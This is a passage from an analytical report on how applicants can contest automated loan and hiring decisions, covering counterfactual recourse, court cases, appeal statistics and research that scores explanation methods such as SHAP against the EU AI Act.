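An applicant can sometimes show that a lender misapplied its rule without ever seeing the rule. Suppose an applicant with 78% utilisation scored 9.5, where higher is worse. Another applicant had 79% utilisation, the same short history, a late payment and several inquiries, and scored 5.5. Under any sensible rule, the applicant with lower utilisation shouldn't do worse, so the lender needs to explain the difference.

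CK's expert recommended that the company give her a list of other people's scores to allow this kind of check. Such a list contains personal data, and removing the names may not conceal the identity of someone with an unusual file, so the data protection authority or a court may have to make the comparison instead. Comparing cases also finds only inconsistency, so a lender that applies a bad rule to everyone in the same way will pass.

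### Advice for the next application

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, distinguish between justifying a decision and guiding the applicant's future behaviour. Principal reasons mostly justify the decision, while counterfactuals mostly guide behaviour. An applicant who receives only practical advice may never learn which facts the lender weighed most heavily against them.

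A counterfactual can mislead even as advice, because acting on it may change several inputs at once. Barocas and colleagues give the example of income and length of employment. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of euros to twice their years in their current job, and requires 50 points. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has been in the job for four years has 48 points. The nearest counterfactual that changes only income is €42,000. If the applicant changes jobs to earn that amount, their years in the current job reset to zero and their score falls to 42.

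| What the applicant does | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a new job at €45,000 | 45 + 2 × 0 = 45 | Refusal |
| Stays a year and gets a raise to €41,000 | 41 + 2 × 5 = 51 | Approval |

The first applicant earns more than the explanation asked for and ends up further from the loan.

Recourse algorithms therefore search through actions a person could take, not just altered inputs. In 2019, Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu published a method for linear models that finds the easiest permitted set of changes or proves that none exists. The proof can be as valuable as the advice, because a regulator may want to know how many applicants can do nothing to get a loan.

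Advice can also expire when the lender updates its model. Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju tested this in 2021 with models that they retrained on corrected, newer or geographically different data, including credit and small-business loan data. Changes that would have worked with the original model often failed with its successor. Their alternative looks for

the cheapest action *a* for which *f′*(*x* + *a*) = approve for every model *f′* close to *f*

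Here *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the current model. The guarantee covers only models within the chosen distance, and the safety margin costs the applicant money. For someone who really owes €4,550 on a card with a €5,000 limit, it might look like this:

| Advice | Amount to pay off | Enough if the limit for "high" stays at 80%? | Enough if it falls to 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce utilisation to 80% | €550 | Yes | No |
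| Reduce utilisation to 70% | €1,050 | Yes | Yes |

A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for six months. The applicant would pay €550 and reapply, and the lender would judge the application by the old limit. That would protect applicants better than a statistical margin, because the lender decides whether to change the rule and would bear the risk of a change.

### Attacking a premise

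Argument-based systems give people something more specific to dispute than a score. The system represents a decision as claims, with other claims that support or attack them, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. In one common scheme, a claim with starting strength *b*, total support *S* and total attack *A* ends up with the strength

*b* × (1 − (*A* − *S*)) if the attack is at least as strong as the support
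*b* + (1 − *b*) × (*S* − *A*) if the support is stronger

In the freelance translator's case, the claim "this applicant's income is stable" starts with a strength of 0.5. The system finds an argument against it, "income fell to €1,350 in June", with a strength of 0.6, and an argument for it, "the same client pays every month", with a strength of 0.4. The opposing argument is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. If the lender requires more than 0.5, it refuses the application.

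The translator can now challenge the premise about June by pointing out that a bank strike delayed one payment until July. If this objection has a strength of 0.8, the attack falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12. The support is now stronger than the attack, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.64 and the lender approves. With an ordinary model, the translator could send the same explanation but could not tell whether it affected the result.

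The weak point is the objection's strength of 0.8. If the system gives the objection 0.3, the attack falls to 0.42, the claim ends at 0.49 and the refusal stands. An officer who has seen the bank's announcement of the strike, rather than the software, should set that strength.

In 2025, Gabriel Freedman and colleagues at Imperial College London published a version in which a language model writes the arguments and rates their strength. It was about as accurate as other ways of using the same models. They also proved that changing an argument's strength moves the result in the expected direction. But they tested it on judging whether factual claims were true, and no real applicants tried to overturn a decision.

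In a 2023 study, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge an invented loan procedure. Participants considered the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. The study measured only how fair the procedure seemed, and a lender could improve that with an appeals form that never changes a decision.

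### Cases that turned on missing evidence

Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to judge how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its source code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In May 2017, a federal judge ruled that the teachers had no meaningful way to check the calculation and let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

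The district had also explained why it didn't correct individual mistakes. Changing one teacher's data would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have altered other teachers' scores. A rerun for one loan applicant doesn't change other applicants' results, but it could if the lender ranked applicants against one another.

In Arkansas, a lawsuit over cuts to home care exposed a different kind of error, in the software the state used to calculate how many hours of help disabled people received. The vendor had used a version that left out diabetes problems, and the program also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which reduced the hours of many of the hundreds of people affected. The result could be wrong even when a person's data was correct and the written rule was sensible, and only someone who compared the code with the rule could find the error.

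Missing evidence can also hurt the company. When Uber drivers in Europe challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud, Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown their qualifications and knowledge. A log entry such as "officer 17 confirmed" would probably have been inadequate too, because it doesn't show what the reviewer was qualified to do or knew.

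### Hiring scores in court

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He had no access to any log or score, but one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge treated the timing as a reason to infer that software had made the decision, and let the main discrimination claims proceed in 2024.

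In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates. To show that it does, the plaintiffs need results by age for large numbers of applicants, since an explanation of one rejection would hardly help. They can't collect those results themselves.

In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold, seeking access to the scores its software gives candidates, which rate how well they match a job from 0 to 5. They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are right, candidates could obtain a copy and dispute errors before an employer rejects them, much as borrowers can with credit reports. The Act would still not require the employer to hire anyone or change how it uses the scores.

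### How often people appeal and win

The figures below come from US credit reports and health insurance, where people or ordinary software made many of the decisions. Lenders rarely publish such figures for refused loans.

| Decision | How many people challenged it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in credit reports, Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers (2012) | About a quarter found a possible error that mattered | Four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change |
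| Refused treatment requests, private Medicare plans (KFF, 2023 data) | 11.7% | Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% |
| Refused claims, HealthCare.gov insurance plans (KFF, 2023 data) | Fewer than 1% | Insurers reversed 44% |

Appeals changed only about 9.6% of all refusals in the Medicare figures (0.117 × 0.817). People and their doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so we can't assume that 81.7% of the refusals they didn't appeal were also mistakes. The credit-report study had a different bias. Researchers helped participants review their reports, so the participants probably found more errors than they would have alone.

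A low appeal rate doesn't show that a system works well. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud. When the state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided without human involvement, it found no fraud in 93% of them. Many of the accused had never received a usable notice, so they could not have appealed in time. An inspector should therefore draw a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody contested, and have someone check the inputs.

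### Can an artifact settle a dispute over the rule?

An applicant who argues that a short credit history should never count against newcomers might seem to need better evidence. There is an argument that no artifact could ever be enough:

1. An artifact establishes facts about a system, such as its inputs, its calculation or its effects.
2. A dispute over the rule is about whether the lender may, or should, treat people in this way.
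3. Facts about what a system does cannot establish by themselves what a lender may or should do.
4. So no artifact can settle a dispute over the rule by itself.

Logs, Shapley values and cryptographic proofs all establish facts, and it is hard to find an artifact that doesn't. Even an argument-based system, where the translator could enter "freelancers deserve equal treatment" as an objection, only calculates the consequences after somebody has decided how strong that objection is.

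Some disputes about rules are about facts rather than what is allowed or right. If the lender defends the penalty by saying that newcomers default more often, repayment data could refute that claim. In Idaho, a court ordered the state to disclose its formula for the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities. Experts found that the formula relied on badly incomplete data, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's procedure violated due process. The evidence was decisive, but the judge still needed the legal principle that a state may not cut people's care arbitrarily.

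The best reply to the whole argument, which builds on that principle, is that the law often supplies what the artifact lacks. Article 18 of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to base a creditworthiness assessment exclusively on credit history. The lender in the example uses four facts, all from the credit report. Unless it examines income and expenses elsewhere in its procedure, an applicant can show that the rule is unlawful with only a list of inputs, without further debate about fairness.

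This reply works where the law draws a clear line. It doesn't refute the argument, since the list settles the case only together with the prohibition, but for the applicant that distinction is academic. Many rules on discrimination are less definite. They ask whether a difference in treatment is justified, and there both sides can bring accurate evidence. Suppose everyone knew which applicants would repay:

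| | Long-term residents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 300 |
| Refused, would default | 60 | 180 |
| Refused, would repay | 60 | 180 |
| Share of refused applicants who would default | 50% | 50% |
| Share of future defaulters the model catches | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reliable borrowers the model refuses | 6.7% | 25.7% |

The lender can correctly point out that refusals are equally well founded in both groups, and a newcomer can correctly answer that reliable newcomers are almost four times as likely to be refused as reliable borrowers in the other group. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect model generally can't equalise all three percentages when the groups' default rates differ. Better engineering therefore won't remove the conflict, and someone has to decide which inequality matters more.

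In Houston, the judge who let the teachers challenge the secrecy of their scores rejected their claim that the scoring method was too irrational to be constitutional, because a blunt method could still be rational. Better evidence about the calculation would have let the teachers find errors in their scores, but they would have had to persuade the school board or the legislature to drop the method itself.

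## Published attempts to match the AI Act to explanation methods

A lender that must explain its refusals has to choose a method for producing the explanations, because the AI Act doesn't name one. Researchers have tried to match the Act's duties to existing methods. The most explicit attempt, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), gives ten explainable AI (XAI) methods a compliance score for each of the Act's main provisions on explanation. Model-agnostic methods work with any kind of model.

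### Ten methods and their scores

Sovrano and colleagues started from 30 surveys that together cover more than 100 methods, and kept those that at least ten surveys cite. They left out models that people can read directly, such as points tables, so a lender can't use the scores to compare using SHAP with switching to a points table.

They rated each method on seven properties, from 1 (not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited). The properties fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Robustness means that an explanation doesn't change for irrelevant reasons and is hard to manipulate. Complexity covers how short and how detailed an explanation is.

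A legal expert among the authors translated the Act's provisions into required properties. Under Article 86, an explanation must name all the factors that affected the result and no others, and it must be stable and short. The article only partly requires resistance to manipulation. The explanation must also concern a single decision that the system has already made, which rules out partial dependence plots. Article 11 and Annex IV require an account of the whole model before anyone uses it, which rules out four methods that explain only single decisions.

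The paper gives the three highest scores for Article 86. The others below follow from its ratings and formula.

| Method | What it produces | Article 86 score | Lowest rating on a mandatory property |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each factor's share of the score | 0.80 | 3 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule that almost always gives the same result, whatever the person's other data | 0.68 | 1 |
| RuleSHAP | A version of RuleFit that uses SHAP values to choose its rules | 0.67 | 3 |
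| CEM | The fewest facts that are enough for the result, and the fewest that had to be absent | 0.67 | 1 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.67 | 1 |
| ICE | A line for each person, showing how the score changes with one factor | 0.57 | 2 |
| RuleFit | A weighted list of rules taken from many decision trees | 0.53 | 2 |
| Surrogate decision tree | One readable tree that imitates the model | 0.46 | 1 |
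| LIME | A simple linear model of the behaviour near one case | 0.40 | 1 |
| Partial dependence plot | The average effect of a factor | Excluded | – |

SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 with Annex IV (0.76). Partial dependence plots rank third in both cases. That is a high rank, given that the plot for the loan model showed an effect of high utilisation that was wrong for every applicant.

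### How SHAP gets 0.80 and Anchors 0.68

A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The formula divides each rating by 5, takes the weighted average within each group, and then averages the groups.

| Property | Group | Weight for Article 86 | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only factors that mattered | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves out no factor that mattered | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 3 |
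| Stability | Robustness | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation | Robustness | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Brevity | Complexity | 1 | 3 | 5 |

For SHAP, this gives

faithfulness = (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.0
robustness = (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8
complexity = 0.6
score = (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

and for Anchors

faithfulness = (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70
robustness = (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33
complexity = 1.0
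score = (0.70 + 0.33 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.68

### What the average hides

Anchors comes second despite having the lowest possible rating on stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory. The loan example shows why instability matters. Two rules explain the refusal equally well:

- If an applicant has a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency, refuse (the score is at least 7).
- If an applicant has a short history, high utilisation and several inquiries, refuse (the score is at least 6.5).

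Anchors searches for rules partly at random, so two letters to the same applicant could give different reasons, such as the late payment in one and the inquiries in the next. Its top rating for brevity offsets this inconsistency in the score.

An average can also give a false explanation a high score. Suppose a lender tells every refused applicant "Your income was too low", although its model doesn't use income. This explanation should get a 1 for both faithfulness properties, but a 5 for everything else, because it never changes, nobody can manipulate it and it could hardly be shorter. Its score is (0.2 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.73, which would put it in second place, ahead of Anchors. Part of the problem is that the lowest rating counts as 0.2, but even if it counted as 0, the false explanation would still score 0.67.

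Legal duties don't offset one another in this way. A short, consistent letter doesn't partly fulfil a bank's duty if the reason it gives is false.

The average could be defended as a way to draw up a shortlist, since a lender can repair a weakness afterwards. For example, the lender could start the random search from the same point every time, so that the same file always produces the same rule, although two similar applicants might still receive different rules. But the lender has to notice a weakness before repairing it. Sovrano and colleagues also publish the individual ratings, which are more useful for this than the average.

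### How reliable the ratings are

The ratings are expert judgements, so another team might well choose different ones. Sovrano and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for estimates, then reviewed the literature and changed every estimate. They settled their disagreements by going back to the research together.

They raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings didn't change. They didn't vary the ratings in the same way, and the Article 86 ranking is sensitive to them. If Anchors had received a 3 instead of a 4 for naming only factors that mattered, its score would have been 0.64, dropping it from second place to fifth.

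The ranking also depends on weighting all three groups equally. If faithfulness counted twice, RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE would all score 0.70 and overtake Anchors at 0.68. Sovrano and colleagues mention that users can change these weights, but their test doesn't cover such changes.

Shanklin and colleagues compare conflicting measures of faithfulness, which shows that researchers don't agree on how to measure it. SHAP's scores of 5 for faithfulness rest on the assumption that they do. The scores are also meant for exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that the approximations people often use may be less faithful.

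The authors state that the scores only help to choose promising methods and don't prove legal compliance. They also say that the ratings have meaning only relative to the other methods in the set, which seems inconsistent with their suggestion that a score can be read as a percentage of regulatory alignment. SHAP's 0.80 can't mean that it meets 80% of Article 86, partly because the article also requires the bank to explain the system's role in the procedure, which none of the ten methods describes.

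### Mappings that don't give scores

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, match 17 properties of explanations to three other areas of law:

| Area of law | Who needs the explanation | What it is for | Recommended type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of company directors | Laypeople and experts in the business | Checking whether a model's advice is plausible | Feature attribution or something similar |
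| GDPR | Laypeople | Understanding and objecting to a decision | Counterfactuals together with feature attribution |
| Product safety and liability | Machine-learning experts | Finding errors in the model | Global explanations or directly readable models |

This is less precise than a score but in some ways more useful, because it starts from what a particular reader has to do. The list of properties includes a procedure for objecting to the decision or its explanation. The GDPR recommendation remains sound, since a single counterfactual probably doesn't meet the standard that the CJEU set a year later.

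Fresz and colleagues are also more doubtful about faithfulness. They say that SHAP explanations, like LIME's, don't necessarily match the model, and suggest checking whether several methods agree. They acknowledge that agreement is weak evidence. Disagreement may not reveal an error either, because two methods can rank the refused loan's factors differently and each be correct by its own definition of importance.

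Their mapping rests on legal analysis and existing research, not on tests with readers or models. It deliberately leaves out the AI Act, so a lender would have to work out how far the GDPR column also fits Article 86.

*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) covers the AI Act along with other EU laws. It sets out five technical properties, such as fidelity and robustness, and five legal ones: fit with the applicable law, fit with the explanation's purpose, truthfulness, intelligibility and accessibility. A developer chooses a method based on the law and the explanation's purpose, checks the resulting explanation against the technical properties and the other three legal ones, then returns to the law to see whether anything is missing.

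One of the technical properties is homogeneity, which means that explanations are equally faithful for different groups. A method could explain decisions accurately for long-term residents but poorly for newcomers, and an average over all applicants might hide the difference. Sovrano and colleagues don't rate homogeneity separately.

The two research teams disagree about whether legal properties can be quantified. Sovrano and colleagues draw on the earlier paper's approach to analysing the AI Act, but Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues hold that legal properties are qualitative and can't be evaluated quantitatively. That goes a little too far, since a court could accept a deadline or a maximum error rate as a test, but they are right that such a number needs a legal reason behind it. Their own mapping doesn't rate particular methods, so a lender can use it to work out what to ask about a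 method but not to draw up a shortlist.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

Few researchers have asked lawyers to judge actual explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) did so for an invented bank that used a random forest to decide loan applications. The experts saw explanations from SHAP, DiCE and LORE, which gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

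The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

Nine people are too few for firm conclusions, and the study covered the GDPR, not Article 86. Still, SHAP's first place in a table based on technical literature doesn't predict how lawyers will react to a SHAP chart.

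### TRACE and its pass marks

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, takes a different approach and monitors the explanations of a system in use. The main measure is the share of sampled decisions for which no available method gives a good enough explanation, so lower is better. The quality of an explanation depends on three things:

- how much of the prediction the eight largest SHAP factors account for (weight 0.5)
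- how closely SHAP and LIME agree on the order of the factors (0.3)
- how stable explanations of similar decisions are over time (0.2)

In the case study, an explanation needed a quality of at least 0.75, or 0.90 for transactions above $10,000. Setting the threshold by transaction value improves on a general rating for SHAP, because a method may work well for most decisions but badly for the most important ones. In the highest-value category, 62% of decisions failed, compared with 23% of the whole sample.

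But the company set the pass marks itself, after consulting lawyers and its own staff. Quality is still calculated as an average, and nothing in that average directly tests whether an explanation is true. For example, eight factors can account for most of a SHAP explanation even if the lender chose a misleading reference applicant.

The evidence comes from one unnamed fraud-detection system over twelve months. The share of poorly explained decisions rose from 11% to 23%, while the model's accuracy stayed stable. Pathak concludes that the company could have predicted six months ahead that it would exceed its limit. The figures don't support this, because the limit was 25% and the system hadn't exceeded it. The paper also reports an increase of 0.8 percentage points a week, but the results in its table rise by only about 0.2 points a week.

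The legal mapping also has problems. Pathak assumes that Article 13 has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires companies to explain individual decisions on demand. Article 13 applies to credit scoring only from December 2027, and it concerns the information providers give deployers. Annex III lists credit scoring but not fraud detection, so Article 13 may not apply to the system in the case study.

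### What a usable mapping would need

A usable mapping would set a minimum for each mandatory property instead of averaging them. Sovrano and colleagues themselves mention fixing minimum thresholds before choosing a method, but their formula contains none. With their ratings, the choice of minimum would decide nearly everything:

| Minimum on every mandatory property | Methods that pass for Article 86 |
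|---|---|
| 2 | SHAP, RuleSHAP, ICE, RuleFit |
| 3 | SHAP, RuleSHAP |
| 4 | None |

The minimum should also apply to a lender's actual explanations, since the same method can work well on a model with four factors and badly on one with 200. A rule might require repeated runs on the same file to give the same reasons in at least 99 of 100 cases. It would also have to specify the test for faithfulness, or the lender could pick the one that suits its method.

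The mapping should name the reader and what that reader must be able to do. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical way to do this. An explanation card accompanies an explanation and states which conclusions the reader can safely draw from it. In the paper's loan example, the card states how much the applicant should save, how long that advice stays valid and which changes could invalidate it.

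For the refused loan, a card could state that utilisation of 80% or less leads to approval regardless of the other three factors, as long as the lender keeps the same rule. Removing both the late payment and the inquiries also leads to approval. Both counterfactuals are correct, but the first is much safer to rely on, because under the second a single new late payment would bring back the refusal. Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help with Articles 13 and 86, but leave it to future studies to test whether people understand the cards better.

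Finally, authorities or courts would have to confirm that explanations passing the mapping's tests are legally adequate. Sovrano and colleagues propose case studies in which legal and technical experts check whether the scores match what the law requires. A data protection authority could run a stricter version by judging explanations of 100 real refusals without knowing their scores. If it rejected most high-scoring explanations, the ratings or the required properties would have to change.

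A harmonised standard for Articles 13 and 14 could then adopt the minimums that passed such a test. The Commission hasn't requested a standard on explaining decisions to affected people, so lenders will probably have to wait for authorities to issue guidance on Article 86 or for a judgment on an actual refusal of credit.
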